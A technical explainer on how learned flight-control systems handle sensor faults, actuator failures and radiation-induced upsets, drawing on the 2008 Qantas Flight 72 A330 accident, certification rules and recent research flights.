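# Robustness of Learned Flight-Control Systems to Avionics Failures, Electrical Faults and Space Weather

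## How a flight-control system works and where a learned controller sits

A flight-control system is the chain of sensors, computers and actuators that holds an aircraft to the attitude, speed and path set by its pilot or autopilot. In many light aircraft, cables and rods still link the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and the sensors, then send electrical commands to the actuators, which move the control surfaces or set a motor's thrust. Engineers normally write by hand the rules these computers follow, called control laws.

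A learned controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from training. The trained part is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The trained function that turns sensor readings into commands is called the policy. Researchers hope that learned controllers will cope with damage that hand-written control laws were not designed to handle. But these controllers depend on the same hardware as any other. Sensors can send false readings, actuators can jam, computers can lose power, and particles from space can change the contents of a memory chip. The effect of such a fault depends a good deal on where the learned part sits in the control chain and on what can take over from it.

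### One control cycle

The Airbus A330 is a good example because accident investigators at the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described its flight controls in detail in *In-flight upset* (2011).

Each cycle starts with three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which each supply airspeed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Three primary flight computers read all three units and check the angle of attack every 40 milliseconds. For most quantities, the software then takes the middle of the three values. One primary computer, the master, combines the sensor values with the pilot's inputs and computes a control order for each surface.

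The master sends these orders to the other two primaries and to two secondary computers. Each of the five computers controls particular surfaces. The first primary, for instance, normally drives the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. It sends a servo signal to a hydraulic actuator, which moves the elevator, and a position sensor reports how far it moved. The ADIRUs then measure the aircraft's response, and the next cycle begins.

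Every step needs electricity, but in different amounts. Sensors and computers stop without it, and large airliners typically power them from 115-volt alternating-current and 28-volt direct-current networks. The ATSB noted that each A330 flight computer has two channels, each with its own power supply, and that the wiring follows separate routes through the airframe. The actuators get their force from hydraulic pressure and need current only for the servo signal and the position sensor. In a small electric drone, by contrast, one battery often powers the sensors, the processor and the motors.

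Engineers usually divide the computing into loops. A fast inner loop controls rotation and attitude. A slower outer loop, called guidance, calculates the attitude and thrust needed to take the aircraft where it should go.

### What a learned controller can replace

Training can supply the whole inner loop. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, distinguish two ways of doing so, starting from a standard description of motion:

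ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the aircraft's state (its speeds, angles and rotation rates), ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the command. The function f describes how the aircraft behaves without commands, and g describes how strongly it responds to them. If both are known, the command u = g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f) produces the desired rate of change ẋ_d. In indirect control, the network estimates f and g, and a formula uses the estimates to compute the command. In direct control, the network produces the command itself. A jammed elevator mainly changes g, while a damaged wing changes both f and g. Indirect control lets engineers compare the network's estimates with what they know about the aircraft.

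A more cautious arrangement keeps a classical controller and adds a learned correction. Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2026), in *Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft*, designed one for the pitch axis of the Cessna Citation X. An algorithm continually re-estimates the aircraft's parameters, a formula inverts the resulting model to compute a command, and a neural network corrects the remaining modelling error. A fixed-gain controller runs alongside them for stability, so the aircraft still has a controller if the network stops working. However, Emami and colleagues warn that a network added to a controller designed for the healthy aircraft can produce excessive commands after structural damage or an actuator fault.

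A network can also act as a state estimator, which works out quantities that no sensor measures directly. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recurrent network, which retains information from past inputs, to estimate disturbances from a quadrotor's recent states and pass the estimate to the policy. During training, the policy learned alongside an "oracle" with access to the simulator's true disturbances. For real flight, the designers added a small linear layer, fitted to a small amount of real data, to remove steady offsets between simulation and reality. An error in such an estimator enters the control loop as a false sensor reading would.

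The learned part may also supply only guidance. The policy in *Reinforcement Learning with Inner-loop Dynamics Estimator for Aerial Manipulation under Uncertainty* (2026), written for a drone with a robotic arm, sets targets for attitude, thrust and arm joints 100 times a second. A separate inner loop, which a network that drives the control surfaces directly does not have, tracks these targets 300 times a second. A poor target sends the drone to the wrong place, but the inner loop can still keep it stable as long as the targets stay within what the airframe can do.

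### Frozen and adaptive networks

A frozen network's weights do not change once the aircraft is in service. On suitable hardware it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, according to the aviation news publication The Air Current. Engineers can therefore test the same function that will fly. An adaptive network keeps changing its weights in flight. This may help after unforeseen damage, but the network in control is then no longer quite the one that passed the tests. Emami and colleagues note that fast learning can also drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" systems and will begin with learned ones, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer.

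The method of training is a separate choice. Supervised learning uses examples with the right answers attached, such as sensor records paired with the true airspeed. Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. An algorithm tries out commands, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The drone with the arm trained with γ = 0.99 at 100 steps a second, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Its training ran 8,192 simulated environments in parallel, each flight lasting at most 500 steps. Practice on that scale is cheap, but it covers only what the simulator contains. If no simulated sensor ever froze, the reward never shaped the policy's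 response to a frozen sensor.

Reinforcement learning does not imply adaptation in flight. Most policies of this kind finish training on the ground and fly frozen.

### Fault, error and failure

A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the loss of function that follows.

The A330 accident that led to ATSB's study involved a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was in the primary computers' software. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) reports that, in a very specific situation, repeated spikes in angle of attack from a single ADIRU could result in a nose-down command. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, one ADIRU began sending intermittent false values, including angles of attack above 50 degrees. The error was a false angle in the computers' calculations. The failure occurred when the computers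 twice pitched down an aircraft that was flying normally. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

The labels depend on where one draws the boundary. If it is drawn around the ADIRU, the spikes were already a failure, with a cause of their own. Certification documents also use "error" differently. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) defines it as a mistake in specification, design, production, maintenance or operation, which would cover the software flaw itself.

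### Redundancy, the voter and common causes

Redundancy means carrying more units than the task needs. A voter compares their outputs and selects one, often the middle value. If three sensors give 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the middle value is a sensible 2.3, while the average is 18.3. The A330 software also rejects the relevant part of an ADIRU for the rest of the flight if the angle of attack it reports differs too much from the middle value for more than a second. The 2008 flaw was in the additional rules that the computers applied to angle of attack.

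Each computer also checks itself by computing its orders twice, once in a command channel and once in a monitoring channel. If the two results differ by too much for too long, the master computer shuts down and the next one takes over. Control of the elevators can pass this way from the first primary computer to the second, and then to each of the secondaries.

Spare units help only if they do not all fail together. A common-cause failure is one event or design flaw that disables several redundant units at once. Airbus guarded against such failures by placing the computers in separate locations, giving the primary and secondary computers different hardware and software, and having different teams program the command and monitoring channels. However, both teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it could reach both channels.

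Three computers running the same learned controller, with its weights frozen, can tolerate the failure of one processor but not a gap in the controller's training. Because the weights are identical, all three computers turn the same misleading input into the same wrong command, and any voter will accept three matching commands.

### Failing safely and staying in operation

In everyday engineering, a fail-safe system responds to a failure by moving to a harmless state. An autopilot that disconnects and leaves the flying to an alert pilot nearly does this. A fail-operational system has to continue its task after a failure. Aviation regulators use "fail-safe" more broadly. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), since replaced, no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. For a fly-by-wire airliner, this means the flight controls have to keep working after a failure. The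 A330 does this by combining computers that shut themselves down with others that take over.

An aircraft with no pilot needs the second kind of system more often because it has nobody to hand control to, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. A light drone over an empty field can cut its motors or open a parachute, but a heavier one above a town has few safe options other than a controlled landing, which requires a working control system.

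### Severity, assurance levels and one in a billion

Certification begins with engineers assessing what would happen if each function on board were lost or malfunctioned. The current US guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts these effects into five classes by severity. Each class broadly corresponds to a maximum probability and to a development assurance level, which specifies how rigorously the item must be developed.

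| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
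| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The last two columns cover different causes of failure. The probability applies to parts that break at random. Design mistakes, whether in ordinary software or in a network's weights, have no such failure rate, so the assurance level sets how hard the developer must look for them.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of one in a billion by division. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is one in a billion hours. The European rules quoted by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, also require designers to assume that any single component may fail during a flight,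 however improbable that failure is.

No one can confirm such a rate by counting accidents in flight tests. According to the ATSB, the entire A330 and A340 fleet flew a little over 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, less than 3 per cent of a billion. The case that a system meets the rate has to rest on analysis, independence between units and rigorous development, and the methods for rigorous development are hard to apply to a trained network. A network with sole command of an airliner's elevators would fall under level A, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not at first accept learned items at level A or B.

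### Learned controllers that have flown

Neural networks first flew in NASA and Boeing's Intelligent Flight Control System programme in 1999, on a modified F-15B fighter. These networks were trained before flight and only estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. From 2003 they updated their estimates in flight, but the control laws made little use of the updates. In flights from 2006 to 2008, with a pilot flying, a network that learned in the air directly corrected the control commands. Emami and colleagues report that it improved pitch control in tests of structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections reinforced. Later refinements helped, and the aircraft retired in January 2009.

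In November 2022, Konatala, Milz and colleagues flew a reinforcement-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet, as reported in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (2024). The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds it moved the control surfaces in set patterns and fitted a linear model to the aircraft's response. It used that model to estimate the future penalty for tracking errors and control effort, and chose commands to reduce it. It used no deep network. It controlled only one axis at a time, following a pitch-rate or roll-rate target after the pilots had trimmed the aircraft. In a companion paper with almost the same title, *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, the team wrote that this was, to its knowledge, a world first for flight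 control that learns by reinforcement in the air.

Five of the 21 trials failed, and in two of those the fitted model was inverted. All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which learning stopped before the assessment began. The eleven trials with continuous learning succeeded, but the researchers also refined other settings during the trials, so continuous learning may not fully explain the improvement. They varied the aircraft by lowering the landing gear or the flaps, but the pilots retrimmed it before the controller engaged. A control surface jamming in mid-manoeuvre would be a quite different test, which the team left for later flights.

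In fighter experiments, an AI agent flies the aircraft and a human serves as the backup. The US Air Force's X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, took part in the first dogfight between a human and an AI in 2023 (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025). In April 2026, agents used live infrared sensor data to steer it towards airborne targets, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). Flights that month also tested safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by the user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). These rules resemble run-time assurance, in which a verified monitor can switch control to a verified backup. Pilots stay aboard and are responsible for safety, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Американський винищувач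 із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*, 2026).

In July 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also controlling the flight of a converted standard F-16. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and the conversion did not alter the jet's core software. The Air Current defines such agents as typically trained by reinforcement learning, but the military announcements give few details of how these particular agents are built.

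Uncrewed combat aircraft have no cockpit switch to fall back on. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reported in November that several had flown together using Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software. Such software can combine trained networks with hand-written rules, so the flight alone doesn't show that a learned controller was moving the control surfaces.

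On small drones the learned part is easier to identify. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a policy whose commands included rudder and throttle flew a fixed-wing drone through a stationary virtual target in five of six passes. It also made the rudder oscillate heavily, as it had in simulation. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy flew a quadcopter in an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. The policy ran on a ground computer and sent commands by radio 100 times a second to the drone, which had its own flight controller, while cameras tracked the drone's position. This set-up made the experiments safe, but it replaced the onboard navigation sensors whose failures matter most outdoors.

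All of these were experimental or military flights. Certified airliners still use hand-written control laws, and civil approval of neural networks has started with systems that advise pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA on how to certify a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. This is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, still calls for new standards and certification processes for safety-critical airborne systems.

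## Faulty sensors and how a learned controller can detect or tolerate them

Engineers sort sensor faults by how the reading differs from the true value. In the table, x is the true value, y is the reading and t is the time since the fault began.

| Fault | What happens to the reading | Example, starting from a true angle of attack of 2.2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | It is wrong by a constant amount: y = x + b | Reads 3.2, then follows changes correctly |
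| Drift | The error grows with time: y = x + ct | Reads 2.2 at first and 2.8 a minute later |
| Frozen value | It stays at its last value | Reads 2.2 whatever the aircraft does next |
| Spike | It jumps to a wrong value and soon returns | Reads 50.6 for half a second |
| Dropout | No value arrives, or the unit marks its value as invalid | Blank |
| Added noise | The scatter around the true value grows | Jumps about between 0 and 4 |

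Dropouts and large spikes are the easiest faults to notice, and slow drift is usually the hardest. The drift in the table is 0.01 degrees a second, which adds only 0.0004 degrees between readings taken 40 milliseconds apart, far less than ordinary noise. Yet after five minutes the error is 3 degrees. A small bias can also stay below any alarm threshold for a whole flight. A frozen sensor is hard to spot in steady cruise because its reading stays correct until the aircraft manoeuvres. Healthy sensors usually jitter a little, so a perfectly constant reading suggests a frozen sensor, though a healthy one that reports in coarse steps can also give a constant reading.

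### Why a plausible wrong reading is worse than a missing one

Suppose the angles of attack in a policy's training data averaged 4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3. Designers commonly rescale each input by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a correct reading of 2.3 degrees enters the network as −0.6 and a faulty spike of 50.6 degrees enters as 15.5. No training example came near 15.5, so training never corrected the network's output there. Many networks extend the trend they fitted at the edge of the data, and the resulting command can reach the actuator's limit.

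A range check will stop some of these values, but it won't stop a reading of 6.0 degrees when the true angle is 2.2 degrees, because 6.0 degrees is within the normal range. A well-trained policy will then respond promptly, as it should to a real 6 degrees. Unfamiliar combinations of normal readings can also cause the wrong response. For example, the training data may include many steep dives and many airspeeds of 250 knots, but no steep dive in which the airspeed never changes.

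A missing reading is easier to handle than a false one marked valid, because the controller can switch to another source. In the 2008 A330 accident, according to the ATSB, the faulty ADIRU marked almost all of its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, and the flight computers were built to ignore invalid data. But it sent false angles of attack as valid, and the computers responded by pitching the aircraft down. The same ADIRU model had another fault, known as "dozing", in which all output stopped, and the ATSB notes that this was considered benign.

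A learned controller can lose this advantage if its software handles missing readings carelessly. A network needs a number at every input, and if the software fills a gap with zero, the policy receives a false reading of zero degrees. Designers can avoid this by adding a second input that is 1 when the reading is valid and 0 when it is missing, and by including missing readings in training.

### When the voter rejects the correct sensor

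A voter protects well against one bad sensor. In the earlier example of 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the readings differ from the middle value by 0.2, 0 and 48.3 degrees, so a voter with a threshold of, say, 2 degrees rejects the third sensor.

Now suppose that two probes have both frozen at 6.0 degrees, while the third correctly reads 2.2. The middle value is 6.0, and the readings differ from it by 0, 0 and 3.8, so the voter rejects the only working probe. The two frozen probes agree, so comparing them cannot reveal the fault. If the aircraft slows and its true angle of attack climbs to 12 degrees, the controller still receives 6.0, a reading that does not call for lowering the nose.

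On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand angle-of-attack probes were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct probe on the left. The A330 and A340 have one of these probes on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. In a sideslip, when air meets the fuselage partly from one side, the right-hand pair can give matching readings that differ from the left-hand probe's.

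Airbus responded by changing how the computers processed angle of attack. The new software could still reject a correct reading if two ADIRUs went wrong together in the same way, but Airbus calculated the probability of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Such a calculation is reliable only if the units fail independently, and two neighbouring probes in the same icing cloud may not. However, a single faulty unit was enough to cause the accident 17 years later, because of a gap in the new software.

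### Qantas Flight 72

The two right-hand probes could together make the middle value wrong, so the new software computed control orders from the average of probe 1, on the left, and probe 2, on the right. It limited how fast this average could change. If either probe differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest time the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring. The computers also stopped using any probe that stayed wrong for more than one second, and ignored it for the rest of the flight.

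This handled a sudden step, a steadily growing error and a single spike. The ATSB found that it could not handle two spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart:

1. The first spike made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds the hold expired. For one sample, the computers accepted the current average with no limit on its rate of change and no comparison with the middle value.
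4. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present at that moment. Its average with the correct 2.3 degrees was about 26.
5. When the spike ended, the rate limit, meant to smooth out false jumps, made the false value fall only gradually.

On 7 October 2008, ADIRU 1 began sending data spikes at 12:40:26 local time. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received many warnings, most of them spurious. They received no instruction to switch off the unit's air data, the one action that would have prevented the nose-down commands that followed. At 12:42:27 the computers responded to a false angle of attack of 26 degrees as if the aircraft were close to a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the angle of attack is too high. One protection added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another added 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain could not have changed the aircraft's pitch with the sidestick.

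The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet, according to the ATSB. Almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The aircraft went into a second, milder dive at 12:45:08 and lost about 400 feet. Twelve people on board were seriously injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 13:32.

Each computer's command and monitoring channels read the angle of attack at slightly different moments, so the false value caused their results to disagree. The computers' self-checks reacted to this disagreement, but the first computer gave up control of the elevators after the first dive had begun. The second computer took over with the same algorithm and later commanded the second dive.

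Airbus had looked at spikes during development. It knew that they occurred on many flights but had seen only a few on any one flight, and the ADIRU manufacturer's analysis had not predicted repeated spikes. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. This is manageable for a small algorithm, but a network with dozens of inputs has no short list of modes to test.

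Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected unit if a similar fault appeared. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive. The redesigned software still averages probes 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold. It also checks each probe for oscillation and rejects the associated air data for the rest of the flight if it finds a problem. Airbus also reviewed how the computers handled other ADIRU data and found minor weaknesses in several algorithms, which mattered only after one unit was lost.

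### What triggered the spikes

Many of the spikes arose when the ADIRU's processor put the label for one quantity on the value of another, so the flight computers read an unrelated number as an angle of attack. ATSB investigators could not establish what started this. They judged a software bug, a lasting hardware fault and electromagnetic interference unlikely or very unlikely, and found "insufficient evidence to estimate likelihood" for an energetic particle striking a chip.

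A particle strike was a plausible cause because the affected unit lacked the error-correcting memory of later versions, similar chips had proved susceptible in tests, and switching the unit off and on cleared the fault. But radiation was normal that day, and a 2005 test that bombarded ADIRUs with neutrons caused shutdowns and corrupted software without producing data spikes. The test is weak evidence, because only one run used the relevant type of processor module. The same unit had also produced spikes in 2006, so particles could explain both events only if two rare strikes had the same effect. An expert advised the ATSB that testing the affected units with a neutron beam was the best way to settle the question, but the aircraft and ADIRU manufacturers did not think it worthwhile, and the test was never done.

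Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey who advised the investigation, considers a particle strike the likely cause. In the Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray*, he says the question "was left open, surprisingly." In *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, Dyer, Ryden and colleagues list such effects as "probably implicated". In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) call the sudden descent of a JetBlue A320 in October 2025 "uncannily similar", but two aircraft can pitch down for different reasons. Dyer's judgement is well informed, but the question remains open because the test of the Qantas unit is still missing.

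*Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, wrongly reports that ATSB investigators deemed a particle strike extremely unlikely. The ATSB used those words about two strikes on the same transistor. It added that strikes on different transistors might produce the same fault, and it did not consider the chance of two such events negligible.

### Checking a sensor against a model of the aircraft

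To expose two probes that agree on a wrong value, a computer needs something other than another probe to compare them with. Analytical redundancy supplies this by calculating what the sensor should read from other sensors and a model of the aircraft. The difference is called the residual:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the reading and ŷ is the calculated value. For angle of attack, a simple model is ŷ = θ − γ, where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and γ is the aircraft's climb angle. It works when the wings are level and the air is not rising or sinking. In level flight γ is zero, so if the nose is 2.2 degrees up, the calculated angle of attack is also 2.2 degrees. The two frozen probes then have residuals of 3.8 degrees, and the healthy probe, which the voter rejected, has a residual of zero.

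The A330's ADIRUs already made a check like this. In straight and level flight at Mach 0.75 or above, each unit compared its angle of attack with its pitch attitude. If the two differed by 0.6 degrees or more, the unit sent a message to the maintenance system but did not warn the pilots. On Qantas 72 the check did not help because it relied on the faulty unit's own inertial data, which the unit had marked as invalid. The other two units were working normally. The ATSB lists a comparison of pitch with angle of attack among the features that, in hindsight, would have prevented the flaw or reduced its influence.

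The difficult part is choosing the alarm threshold. Suppose the residual of a healthy sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the computer tests it 25 times a second, or 90,000 times an hour. If the noise follows a normal distribution, then:

- A threshold of 1.5 degrees gives about 240 false alarms an hour.
- A threshold of 2.5 degrees gives about one false alarm in 19 hours, but will usually miss a bias of 1 degree.
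- Averaging the last 25 residuals reduces the noise to 0.1 degrees, so the threshold can drop to 0.5. The test can now find a bias of 1 degree, but it needs about half a second to do so.

Averaging over a longer period detects smaller faults but takes more time. Requiring an error to persist before rejecting a unit also adds delay. The A330's one-second rule kept healthy units from being rejected over a brief disturbance, but the 50.6-degree spike lasted at least 0.4 seconds and less than one, which was too short to trigger a rejection.

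In flight, gusts and ice can create a large residual even when every sensor is working. A gust changes the true angle of attack before it changes the pitch attitude, and ice changes how much lift the wing produces at a given angle. If the computer responds to this false alarm by rejecting a sensor, the aircraft loses some of its redundancy.

### Learned virtual sensors

A virtual sensor calculates an estimate, ŷ, of a physical sensor's reading. In a learned version, a network rather than a formula produces ŷ. Designers train the network on data from flights with healthy sensors to predict one sensor's reading from the others. They have to leave that sensor's reading out of the inputs, or the network may learn to copy it.

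Hussain (2015), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, built such estimators for the gyros that measure pitch, roll and yaw rate, using a Cessna model in the X-Plane 9 flight simulator. The networks were tiny, some with only two neurons. When the scheme detected a failed gyro, it replaced the reading with the network's estimate. It missed one failure in 105 experiments, but with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. The count of detected failures also doesn't include false alarms in healthy flight. The simulator supplied both the training data and the tests, so the networks were neither trained nor tested on the vibration and imperfect calibration of real gyros.

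A fault detector is more useful if it also supplies a replacement for the failed reading. On a typical short-haul aircraft, losing an engine-control sensor puts the engine into a safety mode with severely reduced performance. *High Reliability Engine Control Demonstrated for Aircraft Engines* describes a programme that aimed to show that neural networks could validate the sensors well enough to keep the engine under normal control until a convenient time for repair. A learned flight controller could benefit in the same way, because a good estimate in place of the failed reading keeps the policy's inputs similar to those in its training.

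However, a virtual sensor calculates its estimate from the remaining sensors, so it adds no new information, and an error in one of those sensors passes into the estimate. For example, an angle of attack calculated from the pitch attitude of a faulty ADIRU cannot independently check that ADIRU. Once the estimate replaces a failed sensor, the system can also no longer check the remaining sensors against the failed one.

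### Sensor and actuator faults at the same time

A faulty sensor and a faulty actuator can also produce the same residual. Suppose an elevator command should pitch the aircraft at 5 degrees a second, but the gyro reads 3. The residual is −2 whether the gyro is reading low or the elevator has lost some of its effect. The controller should discount the gyro if the gyro is at fault, but move the elevator further if the elevator is.

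*Adaptive UAV control with sensor and actuator faults recovery* (Bekhiti, Souanef and colleagues, 2025) addresses sensor and actuator faults at once on a fixed-wing drone in conditions such as icing. The controller computes its commands by inverting a model of the aircraft. An observer, an algorithm that compares the model with the measurements, estimates the sensor fault. The researchers tuned the observer so that errors die away at close to a chosen speed and its steady-state gain is close to one, which means its estimate of a constant fault settles near the true value. With a gain of 0.8, a constant 2-degree fault would be estimated as 1.6 degrees, leaving 0.4 degrees uncorrected.

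A small network, which computes a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, adapts in flight to estimate the faults so the controller can compensate for them. The team proved the design stable using Lyapunov analysis, which uses an energy-like measure of the errors to show that they stay under control. The team also tested the controller in a simulation of the drone's three-dimensional movement and rotation, and reported better performance and robustness under demanding combinations of faults.

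The proof is useful because an adaptive network could otherwise become unstable as it adjusts to a false reading. But it applies to the model's equations, and the tests were also simulations. Ice on a real drone can block a probe, add weight and change the wing's lift within a few minutes, and the observer would have to separate these effects without knowing the true state. Flight tests with deliberate sensor faults would show how well it can do this.

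### Giving the policy a memory

A policy that receives only the current readings cannot recognise a frozen sensor, because a frozen airspeed reading of 70 metres per second looks the same as a correct one. A policy with memory can check whether the reading has changed as the other sensors imply it should. For example, if the accelerometers have shown a forward acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for five seconds in level flight, the airspeed should have risen by about 5 metres per second, so an unchanged airspeed reading is suspect.

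Designers can give a controller memory by feeding it the last few dozen readings or by using a recurrent network, as the quadrotor controller does to estimate disturbances. A network with memory can, in effect, learn its own residual test during training, but engineers then have no explicit threshold to inspect.

The length of the controller's memory limits which faults it can detect. Over two seconds, a drift of 0.01 degrees a second amounts to only 0.02 degrees, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Memory can also prolong a fault's effects, because a spike that enters a recurrent network may affect its commands for some time after the sensor has recovered. The A330's rate limit similarly retained part of the false 26 degrees after the spike had ended.

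### Training with random sensor faults

Memory helps only if training rewards the policy for using it. In training with randomised faults, the simulator randomly selects at the start of each flight whether a sensor will fail and, if so, which sensor, the type of fault, its size and its starting time. The policy receives the corrupted reading, while the simulator calculates the aircraft's motion and the reward from the true state. A policy that dives in response to a false airspeed reading therefore loses reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour commands that also fit the other sensors' readings.

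Faults have to be far more common in training than in service. The ADIRU data-spike fault appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation, according to the ATSB, so a simulator that copied this rate would almost never produce it. But if the airspeed sensor fails in half of all training flights, the policy may learn to give it little weight and fly less accurately when the sensor is working. Designers can check for this by testing the policy separately with no faults, with each type of fault, and with types left out of training.

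A policy trained in this way may tolerate a sensor fault without reporting it. Neither the pilot nor the maintenance crew then knows that the sensor has failed, or that the system has less redundancy against a second failure. A separate residual test can alert them while the policy continues to control the aircraft.

Randomly timed faults can produce patterns that designers did not anticipate. Suppose each simulated flight contains two spikes from the same unit, and the second lasts 0.4 seconds and begins at a random moment within ten seconds of the first. The second spike will be present at the critical moment, 1.2 seconds after the first, in about 4 per cent of flights. A batch of 8,192 flights would therefore contain about 330 examples of the pattern that the A330's software mishandled. The simulator would need to include the software that filters the probe readings, where the flaw lay,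 and to allow more than one spike per flight.

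## Learned control after an actuator or motor stops working

Even with perfect sensors, a controller can lose the aircraft if its commands no longer have the effect they had in training. Actuator faults are only one cause of loss of control in flight, which accounted for over 61 per cent of deaths in commercial flight accidents between 2009 and 2018 (Dally, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, 2021).

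### How a fault changes the effect of a command

Engineers often describe an actuator fault with one equation:

u_actual = Λ·u_commanded + b

Here u_commanded holds one command for each actuator. The diagonal matrix Λ multiplies each command by that actuator's effectiveness factor, λ, which is 1 for a healthy actuator and 0 for one that no longer responds. The offset b is the part of the output that does not depend on the command.

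| Condition | λ | b | Effect of a 10-degree command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy surface | 1 | 0 | 10 degrees |
| Aileron that has lost 70 per cent of its effect | 0.3 | 0 | Equivalent to 3 degrees |
| Rudder jammed at −15 degrees | 0 | −15 | −15 degrees |
| Surface with a 2-degree offset | 1 | 2 | 12 degrees |

For a dead motor, both λ and b are zero.

A weakened control surface turns the aircraft the right way but too slowly, so feedback makes the controller increase the command. A jammed surface is worse because the aircraft loses one control and the other surfaces have to cancel a steady unwanted moment. A rudder stuck at 15 degrees pushes the aircraft into a sideslip, which makes it roll. When a motor fails on a multirotor drone, the drone loses lift and starts to tip at the same time.

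The equation omits travel limits and structural damage. An elevator that can move only 2.5 degrees either way has a λ of 1 until it reaches its stop, so the model must also include those limits. Damage to a wing or tail changes how the aircraft behaves even when no command is given.

One observation is also not enough to separate the scaling factor λ from the offset b. If a 10-degree command has the effect of 6 degrees, λ could be 0.6 with no offset, or 1 with an offset of −4 degrees. A 20-degree command would distinguish the two, because its effect would be 12 degrees in the first case and 16 in the second. Adaptive controllers therefore need the controls to keep moving, a requirement called persistent excitation. Konatala and colleagues added a small sinusoidal movement to the control surfaces in their Citation flights for this reason.

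### When too little control authority remains

*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) models the usual layout of a four-motor drone. Motors 1 and 3 sit opposite each other and turn one way, while motors 2 and 4 sit opposite each other and turn the other way. If such a drone weighs 20 newtons and each motor can produce up to 10 newtons of thrust, each motor produces 5 newtons in a level hover.

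Suppose motor 1 falls to λ = 0.6 and produces 3 newtons when commanded to produce 5. If each motor is 0.2 metres from the centre, the drone tips towards motor 1 with a moment of 0.2 × (5 − 3) = 0.4 newton-metres. It also sinks and starts to yaw, because the reaction torques of the two motor pairs no longer cancel. With the right estimate of λ, the controller can command 5/0.6 = 8.3 newtons from motor 1 to get the required 5.

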